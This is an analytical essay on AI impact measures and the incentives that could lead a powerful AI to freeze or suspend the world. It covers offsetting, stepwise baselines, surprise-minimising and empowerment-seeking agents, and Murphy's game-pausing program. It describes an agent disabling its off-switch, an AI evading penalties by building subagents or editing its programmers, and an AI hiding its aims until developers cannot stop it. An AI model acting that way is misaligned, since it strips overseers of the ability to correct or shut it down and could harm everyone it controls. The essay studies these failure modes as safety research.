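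Suppose that any action by the AI sets the 1,000 features drifting independently of the baseline, and that two features which have both changed almost never end up with the same value. A feature then matches the baseline only if it has changed in neither world, which has a probability of 0.99²ᵗ after t steps. If the AI does its task and leaves the world to drift, its expected penalty over 100 steps is about 57,300 feature-steps. If it does its task and freezes the world, the penalty is about 40,400. Freezing the world lowers the penalty because only the baseline then drifts from the starting values, rather than both worlds.

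The same thing happens with any quantity that fluctuates unpredictably around an average. Let its variance be σ², and let the penalty be the squared difference from its value in the baseline. If the AI lets the quantity fluctuate, the expected penalty is 2σ², because the quantity varies independently in the actual world and the baseline. Holding it at its average reduces the expected penalty to σ². An AI could bring the penalty close to zero if it could predict the baseline exactly and make the world follow it. An AI that can control the world but cannot make such predictions has a reason to hold the world still.

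Using an average as the baseline makes this worse. One definition Yudkowsky tried measures how far atoms end up from the average positions they would be expected to have if the AI did nothing. Every course that next year's weather might take includes storms, but in different places and at different times, so the average of those courses contains none. An AI that held the atmosphere to this average would prevent storms.

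Armstrong and Levinstein's formula avoids the problem by comparing probabilities instead of particular courses of events. If each feature is as likely to have changed by a given date with the AI on as with it off, independent drift incurs no penalty. A freeze changes those probabilities, so it is still penalised. Lindner and colleagues recommended this approach in 2021 and said that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet turned it into a working method.

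In the appendix to their paper on future tasks, however, Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to compare the agent's effects with one particular course of events rather than an average. Suppose a human walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase itself the other nine times. But if the agent compares what happens with an average in which the vase is 90% likely to stay intact, it has a reason to catch the vase when the human knocks it over. They would rather compare each case with what would have happened without the agent, given the same random events. In a simulation, the designer can fix those events in advance, but they add that it is unclear how to make this comparison elsewhere.

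Probabilities also depend on what the AI can foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein count this as an advantage, because an AI that cannot predict an effect will assign it similar probabilities in both worlds. Yudkowsky worried that the approach confuses the AI's knowledge with the world, and asked whether it would permit an AI to release poison as long as it did not know who would be hurt. To penalise this, the variables would have to include total deaths as well as each person's fate. A better forecaster could also trace more of its own effects, so it would find more of the world to correct.

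### Undoing the task

The best-tested problem with the inaction baseline is *offsetting*, in which the AI completes its task and then cancels the benefits. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that cures cancer and then keeps annual deaths at the number expected without the cure.

Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to test for this. A vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The designers want the agent to remove the vase and then stay put. But in the world where the agent does nothing, the vase breaks, so an intact vase is a deviation from the baseline. After collecting its 50 points, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt.

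On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is putting the vase back, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Every penalty with the starting-state baseline also did well, since the vase was intact at the start. With the inaction baseline and a discount factor of 0.99, unreachability and relative reachability both scored 0. The researchers then changed the factor to 1, so that a state counts as fully reachable however many steps it takes to get there. Because the agent can always put the vase back, taking it off the belt no longer counted as a loss, and the agent had nothing to offset. This prevented offsetting for unreachability and for the version of relative reachability that counts only lost options. Every version that counted gains as well as losses led the agent to put the vase back. A version of attainable utility that counted only losses avoided offsetting some of the time, probably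 because the learning process had not settled.

Some offsetting is useful, though. Krakovna and colleagues' later paper describes an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. By closing the door, the agent cancels an effect of its own earlier action, as its designers would want. This case differs from the conveyor belt because opening the door was only a means to the task, whereas saving the vase on the belt was the goal of the task.

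To keep the useful kind of offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues suggest allowing all of it and giving the agent a continuing reward for every state in which the task remains complete. An agent that earned points for as long as the vase was safe would not put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no single state of completion. They add that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects, and that a continuing reward gives the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a diagram of causes and effects instead, so that the agent could cancel side effects but would have to leave alone whatever follows causally from reaching its goal. They had worked this out only for tasks with a definite goal state.

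Naiff and Goel (2023), in their review *Low-impact agency*, argue that short-term offsetting is often harmless or helpful, while reversing a change made long ago could do severe damage because people have since made decisions that depend on it. As a compromise, they suggest that the agent plan over a limited period and compare the result with doing nothing over that period. Effects that appear after that period would then not be penalised.

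### Judging one action at a time

Turner and colleagues addressed offsetting with the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares the current state with the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised when it takes the vase off the belt. From then on, the baseline includes the safe vase, so putting it back on the belt would bring a new penalty. In the Vase level, every deviation measure performed well with this baseline.

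The drawback is that the baseline soon includes the effects of the agent's earlier actions. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing further, so the agent incurs no penalty for breaking it.

This matters for a freeze because most of its effects are delayed. In the world of 1,000 features, suppose the AI imposes a freeze that then maintains itself, and that the same random changes would otherwise have occurred. One step later, the world differs from the baseline in the 50 features the AI disturbed and in about 10 others that would have changed by then, so the penalty is about 60 points. From the next step on, the frozen world is the baseline, so the freeze adds no further penalty. Doing nothing still incurs no penalty, so the penalty gives the AI no reason to freeze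 the world. But if its task gave it a reason, the total penalty would be about 60β instead of 40,400β.

Researchers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate two futures, one where the agent takes the action and then does nothing, and one where it does nothing from now on. Comparing these futures over 100 steps restores the penalty of about 40,400β. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give less weight to more distant steps.

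Rollouts still miss some effects, as the open door example shows. When the agent opens the door, the simulation predicts that the wind will break the vase, and the agent immediately incurs the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the expected result of doing nothing, so closing the door cancels none of the penalty and the agent has no reason to do it. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues therefore went back to the inaction baseline in their later work.

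Doing nothing is also not always safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing would crash the car and spill any coffee inside, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. Following the road would be a better baseline, but it is hard to define without reference to the particular task. Lindner and colleagues add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. They also criticise rollouts that assume the agent will do nothing after its next action, because in such a rollout an agent that jumps never prepares to land.

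The same problem could arise on a much larger scale. Suppose that an AI already runs a country's electricity, water and transport, and that all of them would stop if it did nothing. Its actions would then be compared with a world in which these systems have stopped, so it would be penalised for keeping them running but not for deliberately shutting them down.

### When the AI does nothing

The penalty can also stop the AI from acting at all. Lindner and colleagues call this an *inaction incentive* and expect it in any environment that is highly sensitive to ordinary actions, such as moving about. If every movement alters the weather, every movement incurs a large penalty, and the AI stays idle. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the AI acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because the measure does not distinguish a hurricane from the ordinary changes in the weather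 that any movement would cause. The problem worsens as the AI gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. Limiting its foresight is a poor solution, since it needs foresight to avoid side effects.

Armstrong and Levinstein worried that the weight could be lowered past the useful range, and also that some tasks have no such range. News that an AI had done something could by itself affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of later AIs. If the AI can foresee these effects, it must either do nothing or have a large impact.

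The example of the drifting features shows what could happen as a designer searches for the right penalty weight, β. Suppose again that any action causes independent drift and that the task is worth 50 points. Doing nothing scores 0, doing the task and leaving the world alone scores 50 − 57,300β, and doing the task and freezing the world scores 50 − 40,400β. If the designer starts with a heavy penalty and gradually lowers it, the AI will do nothing until β falls to about 0.00124, and then it will do the task and freeze the world. No positive weight leads it to do the task and leave the world alone, because freezing the world always scores higher. The example assumes that the AI can freeze the world, that it cannot steer the world along the baseline's course, and that the penalty compares particular courses of events rather than probabilities.

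Another approach is to exempt the effects that people want. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty, so that the AI can give useful advice but still has to keep its other effects small. This does not make the advice itself safe. They also describe two AIs, Alice and Bob, that have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies one coordinate, and her impact has to be low assuming that Bob is off. The laser will miss under that assumption, so she can give the correct coordinate without expecting to change anything. Bob reasons the same way about the other coordinate, and together they hit the asteroid. The method fails if either AI can tell that the other is running.

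### Penalising changes in what the AI can do

In 2018, a few months after he had described clingy agents, Turner proposed defining impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. He argued that it was a mistake to define impact as effects on the world, because an agent that tries to keep the world in place will end up clinging to it and causing stasis. His proposal became *attainable utility preservation*, which combines the attainable utility measure with the stepwise baseline.

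The AI therefore loses points for any gain or loss in ability that an action causes, compared with doing nothing. In one of Turner's small examples, an agent stands beside a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. The four goals are to have the floor painted, to have it unpainted, to be inside the closet and to be outside it. Each can score 0 or 1 and has a weight of 1/4. Spilling the paint rules out an unpainted floor, so its penalty is 1/4. Entering the closet prevents the agent from painting the floor or being outside, so its penalty is 1/2. If the agent's task is to paint the floor, it spills the paint and then stops.

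Turner measures these penalties in units based on a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, and sets the AI a limit of a certain number of units. The task score always lies between 0 and 1, and the AI loses a full point if its penalties reach that limit. It will never choose an action that exceeds the limit, because doing nothing incurs no penalty and so scores higher.

He gave several reasons why such an AI would not hold the world still. Its penalty does not depend on the state of the world, so it has no reason to stop people from changing things. The baseline moves forward with each step. The penalty for each action is zero or positive, so later actions cannot reduce the total, and the AI gains nothing by undoing its work. The penalty for increased ability would also prevent a worldwide freeze. To control the weather or halt human activity, an AI would first have to become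 much more powerful. Power is useful for almost any goal, so gaining it would use up the AI's budget long before the AI could stop anything on that scale.

An experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports counting gains as well as losses. They used a level designed by Turner, in which the agent can disable its off-switch to avoid being shut down before it reaches its goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost abilities disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference left it alone. An AI that people can switch off is less likely to maintain a freeze. But counting gains also makes it harder for the AI to make changes that people would welcome.

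Turner claimed that his measure meets even Yudkowsky's standard, which is that it should work for an AI with control over every particle in the universe. Such an AI could reverse anything, so the reference action would have no impact, and a special rule then imposes a penalty of 1.01 on every action. This is more than any task can be worth, so the AI does nothing. Turner called the result trivial and not representative of how the AI would behave in general. The result depends on the special rule and would not necessarily hold for an AI with nearly complete control.

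The most serious objection comes from Armstrong's work on subagents, which Naiff and Goel summarise. Attainable utility measures what the agent itself can do. If it builds a second AI that it does not control, the second AI can gain power without adding to the first one's abilities. The first AI could also persuade a person to act for it. In principle, another system could freeze the world while the original AI stayed within its penalty limit. This would only work if building the second AI incurred a small penalty, a condition that Naiff and Goel say is easy to meet.

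The measure also uses the AI's ability to achieve goals as a stand-in for people's ability to achieve theirs, but a suspension could affect the two differently. Suppose an AI could already suspend all living things and wake them at will. Using this power would hardly affect what the AI could achieve, since it could reverse the suspension within a few steps, but the suspended people could achieve nothing. Turner's penalty is designed to prevent the AI from acquiring such power, so his argument depends on the AI starting out weak and on the penalty applying to every step by which it might become stronger. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about reachability, which a sufficiently powerful agent could preserve while having a large impact.

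Turner listed other ways an AI could get around his penalty, including actions that reduce the impact of people's reactions to its plans, with editing the programmers as an extreme case. He proposed a further rule that would penalise any action that did not bring the AI closer to completing its task, but he had not proved that the rule was sufficient. He later added a broader warning that his proposal treats a reward function as a statement of what the AI wants. He now thinks this is a misconception, because in training a reward mostly determines how strongly each example changes the system. An AI trained with an impact penalty might therefore not have low impact as its goal, and one trained with a badly chosen baseline might never want an unchanging world.

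### The state of research on impact measures

Naiff and Goel's review found shortcomings in each of the three baselines and left open how to set the penalty's weight. They add that designers might lower the weight too far without noticing, because the AI may foresee long-term effects that the designers cannot. Later research includes *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which addresses the weight.

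One proposal in the review, a penalty that Charlie Griffin and colleagues designed in 2022, would let an AI suspend the world for most of an episode and incur no penalty overall, as long as it brought everything back to the expected state by the end. The penalty at each step is the discounted distance from the baseline after the agent's action, minus the distance before it. When these penalties are discounted and added up, the intermediate distances cancel, so the total depends only on how far the final state is from the final baseline.

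Naiff and Goel doubt that any measure of impact can work without reference to human values. They repeat an argument of Armstrong's in which an AI's actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. They suggest training a separate model on people's judgements of how large various impacts are. People might agree about this even when they disagree about what is good, and a cautious designer could use the highest rating that anyone gives. Almost anyone would rate a frozen world as an enormous impact, even if little in it moved. But a capable AI might learn to exploit errors in the separate model. It might also alter its own representation of the world so that its actions seemed to have little effect, and Naiff and Goel found hardly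 any work on preventing this.

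## Other objectives that are best met by a motionless world

An AI can have a reason to hold the world still even if its objective doesn't penalise change. If its score depends on something that change can reduce, such as the accuracy of its forecasts or the safety of the people in its care, it may be able to raise the score by preventing change. A better baseline would not remove this incentive, because these objectives don't compare the world with a baseline.

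### Accurate forecasts

A forecaster can become more accurate by learning more about the world or by making the world easier to forecast. Donald Hobson gave an extreme example of the second in a comment on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), a forum post about a future in which AIs with easily measured goals gain increasing influence over society. Hobson thought that most such goals would lead to bizarre outcomes if an AI pursued them hard enough. His examples included weather-predicting AIs that would "freeze the earth to a maximally predictable 0K block of ice" (0K is absolute zero).

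Hobson did not spell out the reasoning, but a simple scoring rule shows how it could work. Suppose an AI forecasts tomorrow's temperature and loses points equal to the square of its error. Suppose also that tomorrow's temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees even given everything that can be known today. The best possible forecaster then loses an average of 4 points a day. Better science cannot reduce this loss, but an AI that controlled the atmosphere could reduce it to zero by keeping the temperature constant.

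This incentive exists only if the AI is rewarded for forecasting a future it can influence. A model that learns from past weather records cannot change those records, so its training never rewards it for interfering with the weather. Moving things can also be predictable. Astronomers predict the positions of planets years ahead. An AI with enough control could make it rain at noon every day and forecast this as accurately as it could forecast unchanging ice. It would have reason to prefer the ice only if ice were easier to maintain.

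Hobson limited his claim to objectives that are not "intrinsically conservative". The starting-state baseline shows that conservative objectives can have bizarre optima too.

### The dark-room problem

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle raises a similar puzzle in theories of the mind. According to the principle, living things act to keep their surprise low, where surprise is −log p and p is the probability that a creature's model of the world gives to what the creature senses. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping free energy low also keeps surprise low. A dark, silent room seems ideal for such a creature because its sensations there never change, yet animals explore and play. Critics call this the dark-room problem.

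Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this problem as a conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Thornton, an information theorist, poses a dilemma. If a creature takes its probabilities from the raw frequencies of its sensations, the theory implies that it should go to the nearest dark room and stay there. If the probabilities depend on how the creature interprets the world, the dark room is no longer a problem, but almost any behaviour can count as reducing surprise.

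Friston replies that surprise always depends on a model. The variety of a creature's sensations, written H(s), is lowest in a dark room. But living things minimise H(s|m), the average surprise of those sensations given the creature's existing model m. Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 1% at any moment and divides the other 99% equally among eight everyday scenes. If the creature sits in the dark and its model stays the same, it experiences about 6.6 bits of surprise at every moment. If it goes out and meets the eight scenes equally often, it experiences about 3 bits, so it will leave the room even though its sensations vary far more outside.

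On this account, the model comes from evolution and learning. Friston points out that some animals evolved to live in caves and have models that suit the dark. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise explains that a human does not expect to spend long periods in a dark room, although a bat might.

Thornton still thought the theory left too much open. He imagined several camera robots at a football stadium, all of which minimise surprise but calculate probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to see it more sharply. Another does nothing, because it expects images to consist of blobs. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answered that only one model has the lowest average free energy in a given environment, and that evolution or a designer would select it. Andy Clark, the philosopher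 in the conversation, agreed that the dark room does not attract creatures like us but doubted that the principle could explain every important feature of their minds.

The argument has continued since. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* says the dark-room problem rests on a misunderstanding of what "surprise" means. A review of the book *Active Inference* quotes a recent restatement of the objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and also rejects it.

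Friston's reply explains why evolved animals avoid dark rooms, but it is less reassuring about an AI. Animals that expected to sit in the dark without food would have died out, whereas an AI's expectations depend on its design and training. If its model stayed fixed on the world as people know it, a frozen world would greatly surprise the AI. But so would new inventions and customs, and the AI could reduce its surprise by suppressing them, halting development. If the model kept learning from the AI's observations, the AI would soon come to expect a frozen world.

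The dark room also differs from a freeze because a creature in a dark room hides from change and leaves the rest of the world alone. It would have a reason to stop events outside the room only if it cared about things it cannot see.

### Experiments with surprise-minimising agents

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that minimise surprise using a model that keeps learning. The agent's reward at step t is

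r(sₜ) = log pₜ₋₁(sₜ)

where sₜ is the current state and pₜ₋₁ is a probability model that the agent fits to the states it has already visited in the current episode. Familiar states therefore earn more than unfamiliar ones. The agent can also affect what counts as familiar, so it may gain by accepting some surprise early on. A robot that builds a shelter goes through unfamiliar states while building it, but afterwards it no longer has to face changing weather.

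The researchers tested the method in simulations where things happen whether or not the agent acts. With no reward except the one above, the agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, doing as well as an agent that lost a point whenever the blocks reached the top. In two versions of the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid damage from enemies' fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff and to stay on a pedestal while the researchers pushed it and threw objects at it. In another test, enemies chased the agent through a maze with a safe room at the far end. The agent learned to search for the room's doors, but only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

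None of these agents settled into inactivity, because the simulations kept disturbing them. In Tetris, an idle player's board fills up and keeps changing, while a player that clears rows keeps seeing much the same board. Berseth and colleagues chose unstable simulations for this reason and acknowledged that in a static one the agent "may trivially find low entropy policies", meaning it could avoid surprise without doing anything interesting.

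They also suggested that surprise minimisation might help when designers have misspecified a reward, by discouraging unusual behaviour. Impact penalties are motivated by a similar hope, and surprise minimisation, like them, could create an interference incentive.

Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, came much closer to a freeze. Several of them had worked on *SMiRL*, and they wanted to stop agents from hiding in dark rooms. One of their simulations has two rooms, one empty and the other containing moving coloured particles. The larger version has five particles, and the agent can see only a 5-by-5 patch of a 15-by-15 area. The agent can permanently stop a particle within view by "tagging" it.

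The agent maintains beliefs about the whole area, including the parts it cannot see. Its reward is highest when its beliefs at each moment closely match the average of its beliefs so far. These beliefs become less certain when a particle moves out of view, and they change when one moves within view. Once the agent has tagged a particle, it knows where that particle is for the rest of the episode.

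Agents with this reward sought out the particles and stopped them. An agent that minimised only surprise in what it saw often hid in the empty room and left the particles moving. A third agent, rewarded for gaining information, found the particles and watched them but didn't stop them. In a three-dimensional simulation, the belief-based agent tended to approach a bouncing box and freeze it. In a shooting game, it killed monsters.

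A clock illustrates why the reward favours stopping things, not just predicting them. Suppose a clock's hour hand jumps to the next number each hour, and an agent can always predict exactly where it will be. Over a day the hand still spends equal time at twelve positions, so the distribution of its positions has an entropy of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Stopping the clock reduces this to zero. Rhinehart and colleagues make the general point that an agent will try to prevent even predictable changes if it minimises the entropy of the states it believes it has visited, but not if it seeks only certainty.

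This is the closest experimental case to the stasis scenario, although the designers made stopping things easy by supplying an action that permanently halts a particle without penalty. They regarded halting as success. For comparison, they estimated the best possible performance with a program that went to the nearest unfrozen object and froze it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to freeze moving objects from a general reward that isn't defined in terms of freezing, although, as in the sushi level, the agent had a ready-made way to do it.

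The researchers themselves warned that such an agent, if deployed without safeguards among living things, "may learn to trap or destroy them", unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its future uncertainty more. Several such robots in one place would probably try to disable one another for the same reason.

### Avoiding a loss

Tom Murphy's game-playing program is a well-known example of an AI that stops the action to avoid losing. Murphy described it in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), which he wrote for SIGBOVIK, a humorous computer science conference, but he noted that the work was "100% real". The program first examines a short recording of a person playing a Nintendo game and looks for values in the console's 2,048 bytes of memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the player's position in a level. It then searches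 for button presses that raise those values, testing many possible futures in a simulated console before choosing one.

In Tetris, the program stacked the pieces badly and completed no lines, possibly because placing a piece immediately earns a few points. It paused the game just before the piece that would have ended it, and never resumed.

Suppose that in each frame of play a program gains g points on average and has a probability q of a defeat that loses it L points. If a paused game neither gains nor loses points, pausing is better whenever qL is greater than g. In a hopeless position q is close to 1, so even a program that usually gains from playing will pause. If the objective counts only defeats, g is zero, and the program should pause in the first frame if there is any risk of defeat.

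The objective of Murphy's program was to make numbers go up, so the Tetris result is not a pure case of loss avoidance. He suspected that a paused game counted as modest progress, because some values, such as the one that tracks the music, continued to rise.

In Bubble Bobble, the program used the pause button differently. On its last life, it paused for about a thousand frames while it generated possible futures at random. When it found a good one, it resumed and killed three monsters. Similarly, an AI with a reason to stop the world might have a reason to restart it, provided its objective rewarded something that could happen only once the world was moving again and it expected to find a safe way to bring this about.

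Murphy could have prevented the pauses by removing the Start button from the program's options. He disliked the idea of blacklisting a button, but thought the program might pause less often if it could wait by skipping a turn.

### Preventing harm or death

An AI with the goal of preventing harm might suspend people because nothing can hurt them while they are suspended. No published work appears to argue for this possibility directly, so it is an inference from how such an objective would work. Hobson's comment describes a similar case, in which an AI with the goal of curing cancer would wipe out humanity so that nobody could get cancer. An AI that counts only cancer cases has no reason to prefer suspension to killing, because people develop no tumours in either state.

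If the AI's only aim were instead to minimise total deaths, it would rank suspending everyone first, killing everyone second and ordinary life last. A town of 1,000 people with ten births and ten deaths a year would have 10,000 deaths over 1,000 years of ordinary life. If the AI killed everyone at the start, there would be 1,000 deaths, since nobody would be left to have children who would later die. If it suspended everyone safely, there would be none.

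Giving less weight to later deaths changes part of this ranking. If each year counts for 5% less than the one before, ten deaths a year add up to about 200, far fewer than the 1,000 immediate deaths from killing everyone. The AI would then prefer ordinary life to extinction, but suspension would still rank first, with a total of zero.

A very capable AI might also cure diseases and make the town much safer. This would narrow the gap in risk between active and suspended people, but people who travel, play sport and quarrel would probably always face some risk. Suspension would lose its advantage if the AI could eliminate deaths among active people, or if the equipment that preserved suspended people was likely to fail.

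Whether suspending people satisfies an instruction to prevent harm depends on what the designers mean by harm. If they count only injuries and deaths, a person in suspension suffers none. If harming someone means leaving her worse off than she would otherwise have been, suspending her may be a serious harm, because it deprives her of the life she would have led. An objective that rewarded each year of active life would also count against suspension. The designers would then have to decide how many years of activity justify a given risk of death, a judgement that a simple instruction to prevent harm leaves out.

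### Preserving options

Some researchers have proposed giving agents a general drive to keep control over their surroundings. A common measure of this control is *empowerment*. Krakovna and colleagues define it as the highest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state, where mutual information is how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) use a similar definition in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* and test agents that maximise empowerment on several standard control problems.

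In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states that an agent can bring about in a given time. Suppose a robot could build any of 16 things from a pile of planks. Its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If a family burns half the planks to keep warm and the robot can then build only eight things, its empowerment falls to 3 bits. The robot can avoid this loss by keeping the planks away from the family.

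People can also lower an agent's empowerment by being unpredictable. Suppose a robot can turn a light on or off, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. If someone then flips the switch one time in ten, the robot's empowerment falls to about 0.53 bits, because its choice no longer fully determines whether the light is on. The robot can nearly double its empowerment by preventing the person from touching the switch.

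Krakovna and colleagues expect an agent that maximises empowerment to avoid irreversible side effects but also to interfere with others, as agents did in the sushi level under a starting-state baseline. They considered penalising only a fall in empowerment compared with a baseline, but this would miss any harm that leaves the total unchanged. For instance, if the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, it might have as many options as before and so receive no penalty for destroying the sushi.

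There is little experimental evidence that empowerment leads to interference. The empowerment-based agent in Rhinehart and colleagues' comparison did not learn to stop the moving particles. In two of their simulations, it merely looked at moving objects somewhat more often than a random agent did. But it estimated its empowerment from the images it saw, so it may not have accounted for how particles outside its view limited its control.

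The best world for an AI that maximises empowerment is one in which nothing moves unless the AI moves it. A completely frozen world would not maximise empowerment, because an AI that cannot change anything has no control. The AI could keep people in suspension, along with their unused food and fuel, and would have no reason to wake them unless they were more useful to it awake. Rewarding the AI for preserving people's options as well as its own would weaken its incentive to keep them suspended.

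### The structure these objectives share

Most of these objectives tend to penalise losses without rewarding gains. For example, an AI might have to forecast people's behaviour and keep them from harm. A growing child adds to its forecasting errors and may get hurt, but the AI earns nothing for the friendships or discoveries that growing up makes possible. If every event can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, no course of events can score higher than a world in which nothing happens, though some may tie with it, as the Earth where it rains at noon ties with the frozen Earth.

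A motionless world only partly suits an agent that maximises empowerment. The agent can gain from some changes, such as the invention of a new tool, so it has a reason to stop only the changes that reduce its control.

The argument fails when the objective can be met only if activity continues. Suppose an AI earns a point for every unit of electricity that homes use. Homes in a frozen world use no electricity, so the AI would earn nothing. Now suppose it also loses points for accidents. If it earns b points and loses c points on an ordinary day, freezing the world gives it a higher score only if c is greater than b.

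But the reward protects only the activity it measures. The AI could earn its points by running heaters in empty houses while the former occupants lay in suspension. Capping the reward can also bring back the incentive to freeze the world. Suppose an AI has to keep a thousand paperclips in existence. Once it has made them, further events cannot raise its score, but a fire or a curious child could lower it.

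In one experiment on surprise minimisation, Berseth and colleagues rewarded a simulated humanoid both for walking and for being in familiar states, with the two rewards set to similar sizes. The humanoid learned to walk faster than it did without the reward for familiarity, and it fell less often. A steady gait earns both rewards because it repeats the same few postures, while standing still would have forfeited the walking reward. An AI that had power over a society and a similar combination of rewards might keep people working but discourage them from doing anything they had not done before.

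## What would have to hold for a freeze to happen and last

For a freeze to happen, an AI would have to pursue an objective that ranks a frozen world above every other, and gain enough power to act on it. Physics would have to permit the kind of freeze the AI sought, and the AI would then have to keep the world frozen.

### Whether training would produce such an AI

In the gridworld experiments, agents interfered because they followed their objectives closely. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training almost never produces a system that does this fully. They give the name *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* to the belief that it does, meaning that the finished model is the best possible one for its objective across all the situations it will meet in use. They split a model's shortfall from that ideal into three errors:

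shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a model of limited size cannot represent the ideal behaviour exactly. Estimation error arises because developers can train the model on only a sample of situations. Optimisation error arises because training stops before finding the best model for that sample. None of the three can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all are zero, and in practice none is.

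Estimation error matters most for a freeze, because it can change what the system learns to pursue. Maier and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to associate foliage with insects and then failed on insects in unusual surroundings. Similarly, an AI trained with a penalty for distance from the starting state might learn only a habit that kept the penalty low in training, such as walking around vases. Even with power over the whole world, that AI would keep to its habit and would not try to bring about a freeze.

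An AI can also learn to resist change when its designers did not intend it to. Suppose engineers train an AI to keep a power grid steady while people use electricity as they normally do. In training, "supply people reliably" and "keep the readings flat" might call for the same actions. An AI that had learned the second goal would later have a reason to discourage people from using electricity. Maier and colleagues do not find it reassuring that an AI may fail to learn its intended goal. They argue that under strong optimisation, even a small gap between the intended goal and the learned one can end in an irreversible loss of control. If they are right, such gaps make a freeze harder to predict from a written objective without making a good outcome more likely.

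The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) raises a different doubt in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He argues that capable systems understand instructions too well to pursue a crude goal at any cost. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. A similar system, told to change as little as possible, would presumably realise that its users did not want it to stop the traffic. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do with real power. Thorstad's argument is also weaker if the goal comes from a penalty formula used in training instead of an instruction in ordinary language.

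In the agent incidents of 2026, the agents overreached to finish their tasks, not to keep anything unchanged. Anthropic found that some of its models continued with their tasks even when this could cause harm, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that rarely gave up on tasks that looked impossible.

### Whether developers would notice in time

Developers would notice if an AI tried to freeze things while it was still weak. It might stop a clock or block a door, and they would switch it off and correct the objective. Researchers have already caught the simplest form of the mistake this way, in the sushi experiment's world of a few squares.

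The usual reply is that a weak system's good behaviour may not last once the system becomes stronger. AI safety researchers call this a context change. A stronger AI has more options, so even if its objective stays the same, the option that scores best may be very different from the one it chose before.

The world of 1,000 drifting features shows how this could happen. Over 100 steps, a feature that the AI leaves alone adds an average of about 37 points to the penalty (before multiplying by the weight β), and one that it disturbs at the outset adds 100. Holding a feature still therefore avoids 37 points, while disturbing one adds 63 more than leaving it alone. Intervening lowers the penalty only if the AI can hold at least 1.7 features still for each one it disturbs. An early version that had to disturb 20 features to hold ten still would increase its penalty by about 880 points, so it would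 leave the world alone and pass every test. A later version with the same objective that needed to disturb only 50 features to hold the rest still, as in the original example, would freeze the world.

This example leaves out things that even a weak system can hold still, such as a dish on a conveyor belt. Real surroundings contain such things, and a test that included a few of them would reveal the incentive. Testing should therefore work fairly well against a simple penalty for distance from the starting state. It would work less well if the AI benefited only from large-scale interference, as with the AI that controls the weather so that its later actions will not disturb the weather. Developers might also fix only the behaviour they saw. If they saw the AI stopping clocks and exempted clocks from the penalty, it would still have a reason to stop everything else.

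A more capable AI might deliberately hide its aims. If it understood that its developers would replace its objective once they saw it freezing things, it could score higher by waiting until they were unable to stop it. It would have to plan far ahead, recognise that people were watching for such behaviour, and keep up the pretence. Thorstad doubts that an AI's goals will be this badly misaligned. He argues that as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, they become less likely to learn badly mistaken goals, and that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it rests on situations that developers can stage. To find out what an AI would do with control of the atmosphere, they would have to either give it that control or rely on a simulation that it might recognise as one.

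### Why holding still takes so much power

To freeze the world, an AI would need more influence over it than any government has ever had. Most change has causes other than the AI, so the AI could prevent it only by controlling those causes. People would restart the machines it stopped, and some would try to switch it off. Other AIs with other goals would go on building things. Even without any opposition, the AI would still have to prevent storms, earthquakes and asteroid impacts.

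The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many different goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent may find something useful and still not do everything it can to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He says predictions of catastrophe require a stronger claim, that many AIs would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

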